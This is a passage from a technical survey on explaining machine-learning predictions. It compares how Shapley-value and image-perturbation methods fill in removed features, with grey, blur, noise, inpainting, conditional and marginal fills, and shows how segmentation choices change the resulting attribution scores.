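A background row supplies all the missing features together, so they fit one another but may not fit the features retained from the input. Conditional fill avoids such mismatches by drawing the missing features only from cases that agree with the retained ones.

Fumagalli and colleagues work out the difference for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose two features follow a joint normal distribution. Their formulas give the effect of keeping only x₁, which is v({1}) − v(∅).

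| Fill rule | Effect of keeping only x₁ |
|---|---|
| Single reference b | β₁(x₁ − b₁) |
| Marginal | β₁(x₁ − μ₁) |
| Conditional | β₁(x₁ − μ₁) + β₂(x₁ − μ₁)·σ₁₂/Var(X₁) |

Here μ₁ is the average of x₁, and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two features. The extra term in the last row arises because knowing x₁ changes the best guess for x₂, and the model multiplies that guess by β₂. The extra term remains even if β₁ is zero. If the features are independent, σ₁₂ is zero and the two fills give the same result.

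When the model also contains a product β₁₂x₁x₂, correlation affects the marginal formula too, through the term −β₁₂σ₁₂, because the average output depends on whether the two features tend to be large together. This is why the average output over the two background rows in the first table was 6, while the output at their midpoint was 5.

The consequences can be large. Take the small model again, and let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

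| Features kept | Average output, marginal fill | Average output, conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| both | 7 | 7 |
| only x₁ | 2 | 7 |
| only x₂ | 3 | 4 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley scores of x₁ and x₂** | 2.75 and 3.75 | 4.75 and 1.75 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 6.5, but they rank the features in opposite orders. Under conditional fill, x₁ gets credit for what it implies about x₂.

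Conditional fill is also harder to compute, because it requires estimating the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of kept ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as its main disadvantage. The obvious estimate averages over training rows that match the input exactly on the kept features, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it fails for continuous data. If no other row shares any of the input's values, keeping any single feature leaves only the input itself. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches helps, but in their tests the scores depended on how close a match had to be, and they had no principled way to set that threshold.

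### Credit for a feature the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example of what the extra term can do. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features kept | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
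|---|---|---|
| neither | ½ | ½ |
| only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| only x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal fill, x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0. With conditional fill, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so adding x₂ first raises the output from ½ to 1. This happens in half of the orders, so x₂ scores ¼, the same as x₁.

The nonzero attribution to x₂ is consistent with the theorem behind the Shapley value, which guarantees zero for any player that adds nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to the table v, and in the conditional column x₂ does add something, even though the model never uses it.

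The effect occurs in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of them, but the other seven also got non-zero conditional scores. They also constructed a case in which raising a feature raises the output but lowers the feature's conditional score. The model is 100·x + y, and the data consist of the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. The score of y is about 16 at the input (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). In this data set y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y indicates a high x, which raises the expected output.

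### True to the model or true to the data

Nobody disputes this arithmetic. The dispute is over whether the ¼ for x₂ is a mistake.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal fill by distinguishing the properties of a person or object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Changing one real property may change others, but anyone can overwrite one input to an algorithm and leave the rest alone. In their view, finding out how the inputs affect the output therefore means setting the kept inputs to their values and drawing the others as though nothing had been set, which is what marginal fill does. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP scores by conditional fill and used marginal fill as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue instead that marginal fill was right and that attempts to improve on it made things worse.

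Merrick and Taly agree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports that they find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect. Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical worry that, if a fairness rule bars a model from using some feature, a conditional score could convince an auditor that a compliant model had broken the rule.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on columns of motion-sensor readings. They took the correct answer to be the slope times the feature's distance from its average, and marginal scores came closer to it. This is weak evidence, because that quantity is the marginal score of a linear model, so someone who prefers conditional fill would not accept it as the correct answer.

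The main objection to marginal fill is that it evaluates the model on cases that cannot exist. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, mention patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and people who graduated before they were born. Training data contain few or no such cases, so training has not kept the model's outputs sensible there. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised the same objection for risk management, where marginal fill can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated features.

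Mase and colleagues avoid the problem by using only rows from the data. For each set of kept features, their method averages the model's outputs for the real people who resemble the target person on those features. This can give credit to features the model doesn't use, which they regard as an advantage. A lender's model may leave out a protected attribute and still disadvantage people who have it, through related columns. Marginal fill must give the attribute zero credit, but their method can reveal the connection even if the attribute was never in the training data. They also point out that when two columns are nearly identical, training may put all the weight on either one. Marginal scores then depend on which column got the weight, whereas their method treats the two alike.

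*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave the dispute its usual name. It argues that neither fill is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application, because marginal scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the system the model describes. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) objects that conditional scores are true to both the model and the data, but it still prefers marginal scores in court and conditional scores in a hospital.

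The slogan is a good guide to which question each fill answers, but it makes both fills sound better than they are. Marginal scores describe the model's behavior partly on inputs that nobody will ever submit. Conditional scores reflect association in the data, so a feature can get credit because it shares a cause with another feature or is an effect of it. An auditor also can't use them to determine whether a model reads a column or could merely infer it. The 2023 paper offers a useful remedy by splitting each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes through dependent features. In the example with two equal inputs, the ¼ for x₂ would belong entirely to the second part.

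The methods in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) require the user to supply a causal graph, and they pass credit back along it only from an effect to its causes. If a model uses only the activity of one gene, the protein that regulates the gene also gets credit, by design. Both sides in the dispute call their scores "interventional", which can confuse readers because Janzing and colleagues use the word for overwriting an input in the computer, while in the causal methods it refers to changing something in the world.

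Researchers have not settled on whether to fill in missing features from the marginal or the conditional distribution. *InstaSHAP* (2025), for example, uses conditional scores throughout, while Michiels and colleagues still describe accounting for dependencies as contested.

### A reference prediction

Two methods from 2026 do not use a fixed reference input. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines information as missing when the classifier outputs the same probability for every class. The method requires the image, the class to explain and the network, and it has four steps.

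1. Find the shortest path from the network's current prediction to the uniform one. The square roots of the class probabilities form a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1, and the path is an arc on that sphere (a *Fisher–Rao geodesic*).
2. Place waypoints along the arc, more of them if it is long.
3. Change the image step by step so that the network's prediction moves towards each waypoint in turn. Each step has a maximum size, and smoothness penalties discourage speckled changes.
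4. Add up the gradients of the class score along this sequence of images, as integrated gradients does along its straight line, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the last image to the original.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks in an insertion test that also measures whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the model's confidence. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for the blur path and 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. The blur path did better on the standard insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests removed pixels by blurring. FRInGe was also slower, taking 44 to 319 seconds per image, while integrated gradients with 300 steps took 2 to 15.

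The method still has a reference input, the last image it reaches, which differs for every photograph and network. The scores add up approximately to the difference in output between the original image and this last one. The method may also fail to reach its target, a uniform prediction. For ResNet-50, even without the limit on pixel changes, the final prediction was on average 2.4 away from uniform, on a scale where 0 is exactly uniform and 6.9 is complete certainty. The distance tended to be larger with the limit.

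Many different images can make a network undecided, and the smoothness penalties help determine which one the method finds. In one example without them, the prediction changed substantially while the image still looked almost like the original. The user therefore has to choose the smoothing strength, the limits on each step, and the target prediction, which could be a tie between two classes instead of a uniform one. A uniform prediction is easier to justify than a black image, but the heatmap still depends on these other choices.

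### Revealing the input gradually

Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG replaces each point on the path with a distribution. For an image, every colour value of every pixel starts as a normal distribution with the average and spread of the data. The distribution's centre then moves towards the pixel's actual value while its width shrinks, from 1 to 0.25 in the main experiments. At each stage, the method estimates the network's average output over images drawn from these distributions. A pixel's score is the part of the change in this average output that comes from changes in its own centre and width.

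For tabular data, the method starts with all of each column's values from the training data and gradually gives more weight to those close to the actual value. It requires only the model's outputs, so it also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees.

Averaging is meant to reduce the influence of whatever lies on the path. To test this, Murphy and Shrestha placed a bump in a function of two variables, well away from the input, and moved it in a circle around the reference. The scores from integrated gradients changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the reference to the input. Reveal-IG showed a weaker version of the same effect.

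On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Reveal-IG had an advantage in tests that use the sign of the attribution scores. When only pixels with positive scores counted as evidence, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.234 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.104 for the next best method. When the test ignored signs, Reveal-IG (0.196) and the blur path (0.199) were about equal. On three tabular data sets, Reveal-IG's scores were among the most stable under small changes to the input, but a standard SHAP estimate was slightly better at predicting which features push the output up or down. Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image instead of 0.17, and about 1.5 seconds per table row instead of a few milliseconds.

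Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that their method replaces the choice of a reference with a choice of distributions and a path through them. Their distributions treat all pixels or columns as independent, so the method can be criticized, like marginal fill, for querying the model on combinations that never occur. Because some noise remains at the end of the path, the scores add up to a change in average output, not exactly to the output for the image itself.

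### Eight variants in front of analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these differences matter to the people who read the scores. It compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in missing features. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, judging whether each case was risky. They saw the model's score with one of the eight explanations or with none. The cases came from five data sets, including real financial transactions, and the display was always the same.

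The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Source of the missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average of the data | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
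| Marginal fill, rows intact | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal fill, each column separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional fill | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background rows with selected outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably made the analysts more accurate, but several made them more confident, with conditional fill raising confidence the most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its help justifies. The clearest explanations came from drawing each column separately, which accounts least for how features go together, so clarity to a reader seems a poor guide to which side of the dispute is right.

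The composition of the background set also affects the results. In the last row of the table, selecting background rows by the model's output raised the insertion score from 0.75 for ordinary marginal fill to 0.95, but produced the least stable scores of all eight versions.

The accuracy results leave room for moderate effects in either direction. The standard error for marginal fill with intact rows is 0.14, so its true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1. The comparison is also complicated because analysts saw less accurate scores for some versions than for others. To make all eight versions equally fast, the researchers trained a model to predict each kind of score. For most versions, the model picked the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation at least 80% of the time, but it did so only 63% of the time for conditional fill and 53% for counterfactual cases,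 the two versions that raised confidence most.

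## Filling removed image regions: grey, blur, noise and inpainting

Image methods mostly fill a removed region with a single colour, random noise, a blurred version of the original pixels, or the output of an *inpainting* model, a generative network that continues the surroundings into the gap. A missing value in a table can be copied from another row, but copying pixels from other photographs would produce a collage. Some networks can also run without the region, so it needs no fill.

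With any of these fills, the model's output can change because the information in the region is gone or because the fill has introduced something new. An attribution is supposed to measure only the effect of the lost information.

### One bird, four fills

Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a bustard, a large ground-dwelling bird, with a probability of 0.996. When they filled the bird's outline, the probability fell to 0.050 with grey, 0.020 with blur, and 0.001 with either random noise or inpainting. The bird's shape is still visible in the grey, blurred and noisy versions, while the inpainted version shows only plausible background.

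They then did the same to 1,000 bird photographs and counted how many the classifier Inception-v3 still got right.

| Bird's outline filled with | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen sum this up by saying that photographs with the object blurred or greyed out are three times more recognizable to classifiers than inpainted ones. That ratio holds for blur, but it is only 1.5 for grey, and noise left fewer birds recognizable than inpainting did. The low percentage for noise is also hard to interpret, because the noise may have hidden the birds well or disrupted the network's response to everything around them.

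The fill rules differ in what they leave in and what they add, and therefore in which regions they tend to highlight.

| Fill rule | What it leaves in | What it adds | What tends to score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | the region's outline | hard edges and flat patches | the object, but also much of its surroundings |
| Noise | the region's outline | speckle and sharp contrasts | much the same as for a constant colour |
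| Blur | coarse shapes and colours | unnatural softness | small details and fine texture |
| Inpainting | whatever the surroundings imply | invented content | things the surroundings do not predict, often the main object |
| Dropping the patch | the position of the gap | an incomplete set of patches | regions the network uses and cannot replace from the rest |

### Grey and black patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how filling image regions with a constant colour affects a network's predictions. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into small square patches and blacked out more and more of them. The network was ResNet-50, a *convolutional network*, which slides small filters across the picture and therefore needs a value at every pixel. Its prediction for a photograph of a flatworm changed to crossword puzzle, jigsaw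 puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original one. With half of it black, they were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The researchers call this effect *missingness bias*. Filling the patches with the average colour of the data, a random colour or random pixels also produced it.

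Agarwal and Nguyen found the same pattern in the images that LIME generates. They made 100,000 versions of 200 photographs by painting random segments grey. The classifier gave about a fifth of these versions one of just three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-woods, a greyish mushroom with ragged layers. When an inpainter filled the segments instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

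The bias can make the background look more important than the object. In one of their photographs, the classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while painting random parts of the background grey, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Inpainting the same two areas instead gave probabilities of 0.840 and 0.898, respectively. The probability dropped to 0.001 only when the inpainter removed the car.

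A milder form of this effect explains why occlusion heatmaps often show a large blob around the object. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a square across 1,000 photographs. At positions outside the object's bounding box, a grey square changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted square changed it by 0.04.

Explanations built on such outputs are unstable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and compared the top-scoring patches for every pair of colours. The lists agreed barely more than random lists would. The researchers also found that blacking out random patches changed the prediction about as often as blacking out LIME's top patches. The bias had therefore affected both the explanations and the test meant to check them.

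### Blur and the smallest mask

Five years earlier, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had tried to avoid such artefacts by blurring. Their method gives every pixel a mask value m between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). They defined three fills:

- constant: m·x + (1 − m)·(average colour)
- noise: m·x + (1 − m)·(random value)
- blur: a weighted average of the pixel's neighbourhood, which is wider where the mask removes more. At full strength the blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

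The method then searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier fail. It starts from a circle in the middle of the picture and adjusts the mask step by step to minimise

λ × (amount removed) + f(filled image),

where f is the probability of the class and λ sets the price of removing more. The finished mask is the heatmap.

This search readily finds weaknesses in the network. In one photograph, with a constant fill, the mask introduced sharp shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi explain that constant colours and noise can create sharp contrasts more easily than blur, and they made blur their default. They also kept the mask coarse and smooth and shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search, so that it could not depend on one exact pattern.

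To check that the masks marked regions and not artefacts, they simplified the masks into plain shapes and applied these to 5,000 photographs with all three fills. The probabilities fell quickly with each fill, even though the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the regions matter to the classifier, but weaker evidence that they are the smallest such regions, since grey patches lower the probability almost anywhere.

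The masks could also reveal surprising associations. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, even though a jar of sauce was also in view. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, and the ones they looked at seemed to confirm this.

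Blur often removes too little information, which is the opposite of grey's weakness. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, at the strength Fong and Vedaldi had used, and the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. For some photographs it stayed around 0.9. A search for the smallest mask cannot succeed on these photographs, because the class remains recognizable even when the mask covers the whole picture. Jain and colleagues could often guess the label of a fully blurred photograph by eye. In their tests, blur gave the ResNet a weaker missingness bias than constant colours did, but the remaining information may explain part of that improvement.

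Objects that a network recognises by coarse shape or colour therefore get too little credit. Fine detail gets relatively more, as it does in path methods that use a blurred reference.

*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference between two fills can be. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise nine kinds of photographic composition, such as "diagonal", "symmetric" and "rule of thirds". Experts marked the regions of each photograph that made its label apply. The researchers then either blurred these regions or filled them with the mean colour. They measured the drop in the *logit*, the raw class score before conversion to a probability, and the share of predictions that fell below the threshold for assigning the label.

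| Region changed | Logit drop, blur | Logit drop, mean colour | Labels lost, blur | Labels lost, mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts | 1.02 | 2.03 | 10% | 21% |
| Random, same area | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2% | 3% |
| Predicted by a segmentation network | 1.16 | 2.80 | 12% | 28% |
| Whole photograph | 2.31 | 4.08 | 26% | 76% |

Filling the same masks with the mean colour had about twice the effect of blurring them. This is consistent with composition depending on layout, which blurring preserves. Even blurring the whole picture removed only a quarter of the labels. The mean colour is not a neutral fill either, because 24% of the labels remained when it covered the whole picture.

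Dadras and colleagues tested seven kinds of region, including three further sets of computer-selected masks. The size of the logit drop depended heavily on the fill, but the order of the regions by average drop over many photographs was the same under both fills. The order could still change with the fill in a single photograph.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) criticized blur and noise fills for testing how a classifier responds to images unlike any it was trained on. They instead looked for the region that would change the output most if it were replaced with plausible alternatives. This approach, conditional fill, uses a generative network to approximate the unknown distribution of the missing pixels. One network can handle any mask, but it may return a single fill where many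 would be plausible.

"Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation" compared six ways to fill a removed region. Three were the average colour, a blurred copy of the picture and random colours. The other three used the pixels that were still visible: the average of those nearby, and two generative networks, the better of which copies texture from elsewhere in the picture. For each fill, the paper searched for the smallest region that preserved the classification when the rest of the picture was filled in.

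On 1,971 photographs, the heatmaps from the better generative network had the smallest share of highlighted pixels outside the box around the object. A second test, on 1,533 photographs, removed pixels in order of their heatmap score and counted how many removals it took to lower the class score by a given amount. Heatmaps made with the generative fills again needed the fewest. This test filled the gaps with the same generative network, which could have favoured that network's own heatmaps. But the heatmaps from the other two context-based fills also beat those from the average colour, blur and random colours, so matching the test probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

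Agarwal and Nguyen put an inpainter into three existing methods without changing anything else. The error in locating the object fell modestly, from 41.9% to 39.0% for a sliding grey square, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.0% for a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method. Drawing a box around the entire photograph gives an error of about 39%, so the sliding square was of little use with or without the inpainter.

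The gain in stability seems more important. LIME tests a random sample of masks, and with grey fills its heatmap may change noticeably from one sample to the next. Most greyed versions of a photograph get a probability near zero whichever regions are hidden, so the linear model has little to fit. With inpainted fills, the probability of a dog breed dropped mainly when the dog's eye was missing, and the heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the eye. However, grey fills gave more stable heatmaps for many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

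The two groups disagree about what to inpaint. Chang and colleagues prefer to keep a small region and fill in everything else. They found that searching for a region to delete produced more artefacts, since a fill can succeed by accidentally raising the score of any of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen object that inpainters learn to fill holes in a background, not to invent a whole scene around an object. When they kept only the bird and inpainted the rest, feathers and beaks appeared in the background, which put evidence for the class back into the image. Both objections seem right, and they suggest that the choice should depend on which gaps the inpainter fills well.

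Inpainting is also slow. The inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a GPU, so filling the images for a LIME run with 1,000 masks takes over three minutes.

### The husky in the snow

The most serious objection to inpainting concerns classifiers that rely on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME, which used grey fills, correctly highlighted the snow.

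Suppose an inpainter had filled the gaps. When a missing patch of snow is surrounded by snow, the most plausible fill is more snow. The picture barely changes, the output stays the same, and the patch scores about zero. Because the fill restores the snow the classifier relied on, the heatmap doesn't reveal that faulty reliance.

In a simple model of this effect, a picture consists of a husky and three patches of snow, and the output for "wolf" is the share of the three patches that show snow. A grey patch counts as no snow. The inpainter fills every gap with snow if any snow is visible. If only the husky is visible, it produces a snowy scene half the time, and if nothing is visible, it does so a fifth of the time.

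| Fill and method | Score of each snow patch | Score of the husky |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, occlusion | 0.33 | 0 |
| Grey, Shapley value | 0.33 | 0 |
| Inpainting, occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Inpainting, Shapley value | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Occlusion removes one patch at a time, so the inpainter can always extend the remaining snow into the gap, and the explanation is blank. The Shapley value still gives credit to the snow because it also measures the effect of adding patches to an empty picture, where the first patch of snow raises the average output from 0.2 to 1. But it also gives some credit to the husky because a husky makes snow more likely, even though the classifier ignores the husky. Unused columns get credit under conditional fill for the same reason.

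Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that inpainting does not really remove a feature, because it replaces the feature with synthetic content that depends on the inpainting algorithm. They add that a fill can look realistic to people and still be unlike the training data.

A defender of inpainting can reply that the score measures the evidence in a region that its surroundings cannot supply. Chang and colleagues ask what would happen if plausible alternatives replaced the region, and for one patch in a snowy field, those alternatives are all snow. The patch therefore has almost no such evidence and scores zero, while the only visible eye of a dog may have a lot.

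The reply is sound, but it doesn't cover the use many people have in mind, which is checking for shortcuts. They want to know whether the classifier uses the snow at all, even if the snow is everywhere. To find out, they have to replace it with something other than snow, however implausible that is for the scene.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, made both kinds of change. They tested a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They first replaced the seals with inpainted ice or water, and the network then detected nothing in 36 of 44 photographs. The ice and water were therefore usually not enough to trigger a detection, but they might still have contributed to detections when the seals were present.

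In the second test, which addressed that possibility, the researchers cut out the seals and placed them on 15 new backgrounds, including cities, deserts and offices. The detection was lost in only 42 of the 660 composite pictures (6.4%). Losses were more common on beaches (32%), perhaps because sand hid some of the seals' features. Together, the two tests make a shortcut like the one with the snow unlikely, which the removals alone could not have shown.

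In a third edit, the researchers tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a convincing boat, and the network labelled half of these boats as seals. The details of a fill can matter a lot. In one case, the network made no detection for one replacement but made one with a confidence of 0.45 for another that looked similar. The researchers recommend inpainting over blurring and masking, but their main results don't compare these methods on the same photographs, so the evidence is more about the detector than about which fill explains it best.

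### Weighing removal against realism

A fill should remove the information in a region and still leave an image that the network can handle. *Back to the Baseline* measured both properties for a range of fills. It measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell, and realism by comparing the network's internal activations for the filled image with those for its nearest neighbour among ordinary images. Fills that removed more information also moved the images further from ordinary ones, and using an inpainting model did not avoid this trade-off.

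The proposed remedy is a fill that depends on the network but not on the photograph. An optimiser creates an artificial image for which all activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, and pixels from this image fill the gaps. The fill cannot restore the snow around a husky because it does not use the surrounding pixels. It achieved a better balance than the existing fills, but using zero activations as the reference is still a choice.

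Qiu and colleagues keep the crude fills but give unrealistic pictures less weight. Their method multiplies the classifier's output for each filled picture by a number between 0 and 1. The number is 1 if the picture resembles some class at least as closely as the original photograph does, 0 if it resembles one no more closely than an entirely grey picture does, and proportional in between. But a picture may also resemble no class because the fill has cleanly removed the object, so the weighting could suppress the cases that matter most.

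A third approach tries several fills on each photograph. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this for *concept attribution*, which scores something people can name, such as a smile, instead of single pixels. It hides the relevant region with each of seven fills, including blur, black, white, the mean colour and a shift in hue. A separate network trained to match pictures with text then measures which fill hides the concept best, and the method uses only that fill to score the concept.

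Choosing among seven fills avoids obvious failures, such as using black to hide black hair. But a fill that hides a smile from one network may not hide it from the network under study. The fill also varies between photographs, so two photographs can get different scores partly because their fills differ. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the ranking of concepts rather than the individual values. They tested their rankings against the effect of blacking out hand-labelled or computer-drawn regions. The rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.62 for faces and 0.26 to 0.34 for objects and scenes. Because the reference itself uses black as the fill, the test cannot show that choosing among seven fills is better than always using black.

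### Networks that accept missing patches

Some networks do not need a fill. A *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a *token*, which also encodes the patch's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so a program can remove a region by deleting its tokens before running those layers.

Jain and colleagues compared removing patches from the transformer's input with blacking them out for the ResNet. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. For the same flatworm image with the same patches missing, it predicted either the original label or "sea slug". Fill colour does not matter with this method because the removed patches are not filled. When the researchers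 deleted the patches that LIME had scored highest, the prediction changed much sooner than with random patches, so the test could now be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of deleting them, the transformer still did much better than the ResNet, though deletion worked best. The result therefore does not show that deletion alone solves the problem, and deletion cannot be used with convolutional networks.

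Methods that fade a region gradually, such as Fong and Vedaldi's, cannot use deletion, because a token is either present or absent. Deletion also removes a whole patch even when the region's edge cuts through it. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the shape of the gap is still available to the network in principle, as the grey bird's silhouette was, but in practice the transformer seems to make little use of it.

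Other networks can instead be trained on images with regions removed. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet on photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out. Its predictions changed much less when patches were missing, and LIME's top patches affected those predictions more than random patches did. A transformer trained with half of its tokens missing behaved much like the ordinary one, so transformers that drop tokens may not need the extra training.

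The obvious drawback is computing time, since each of the larger networks took about 20 hours to train on four graphics processors. Fine-tuning an existing network on masked pictures should take less time than training a new one. The more basic problem with both is that the resulting network has different weights from the original, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original, as Jain and colleagues point out. This problem doesn't arise if the mask-trained network is also the one in use, but that requires someone to plan for explanations before deployment.

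Training on masks also changes what the attribution scores measure. A network trained to classify partly hidden photographs ideally learns how likely each label is given the visible pixels, so its outputs resemble those of conditional fill. If a patch of snow is missing, the network can rely on the remaining snow, and the missing patch may again score close to zero. The hard edges of the mask no longer distort the network's output, but the scores can still hide its reliance on snow, as in the husky example.

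A network may also learn to use the fill as evidence. Miketek, Barchielli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to recognise the style of paintings from irregular fragments (*Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification*). One network received the fragments on a plain background, another ignored patches that contained only background, and a third received fragments that an inpainter had extended to full squares.

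The network trained on inpainted squares was the most accurate of the three, at 63.6%, compared with 62.4% for the network that ignored the background and 61.1% for the one trained with a plain background. But on 100 test fragments, an average of 28% of its positive attribution fell on the inpainted area, whereas about 10% fell on the background for the other two networks. Training had made the fill familiar to the network, which treated some of it as part of the painting.

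## How the segmentation changes the highlighted regions

The image must be divided into regions before a method can remove and fill them. LIME, SHAP for images and most other methods that hide parts of a picture score segments instead of single pixels. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, explain that the information in an image lies mostly in the relationships between many pixels, so changing a single pixel rarely affects the prediction. Using segments also reduces computation, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels to score but only about 50 segments.

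In most of these methods, every pixel in a segment gets the same score, so the heatmap can only highlight whole segments.

### Dividing the same photograph

The simplest segmentation is a grid of equal rectangles, which ignores what the picture shows. Superpixel algorithms instead follow its colours and edges. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes four of these algorithms, and more recent work also segments pictures with neural networks trained to find objects.

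| Method | How it forms segments | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | joins neighbouring pixels so that differences are small within a segment and large between segments | very uneven sizes and shapes |
| Quickshift (LIME's default) | links each pixel to one in a denser area of similar colour and position | no direct control over number or size |
| SLIC | assigns pixels to the nearest of several evenly spaced centres, by colour and position, then moves the centres and repeats | compact segments of similar size |
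| Compact watershed | treats edges as ridges and floods the picture from chosen starting points | small, even segments |
| Segment Anything | a trained network proposes outlines of objects and their parts | whole objects, with overlaps and gaps |

LIME requires every pixel to belong to exactly one segment, so the output of Segment Anything must be cleaned up first. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below the wholes that contain them. It normally uses only the top level and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment. An airliner can then be a single feature, whereas a superpixel algorithm might split it into a dozen.

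Automatic superpixels can also combine different objects in one segment. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that these superpixels depend on meaningless image details, which makes LIME sensitive to small amounts of added noise. The explanation may then change mainly because the segments have moved.

### Merging parts changes their credit

The segmentation affects the scores even if the fill rule stays the same. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when an animal's head, body and tail are all visible, and 0 when any of them is grey. The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts can be added. The part added last contributes the full 1, and each part is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3.

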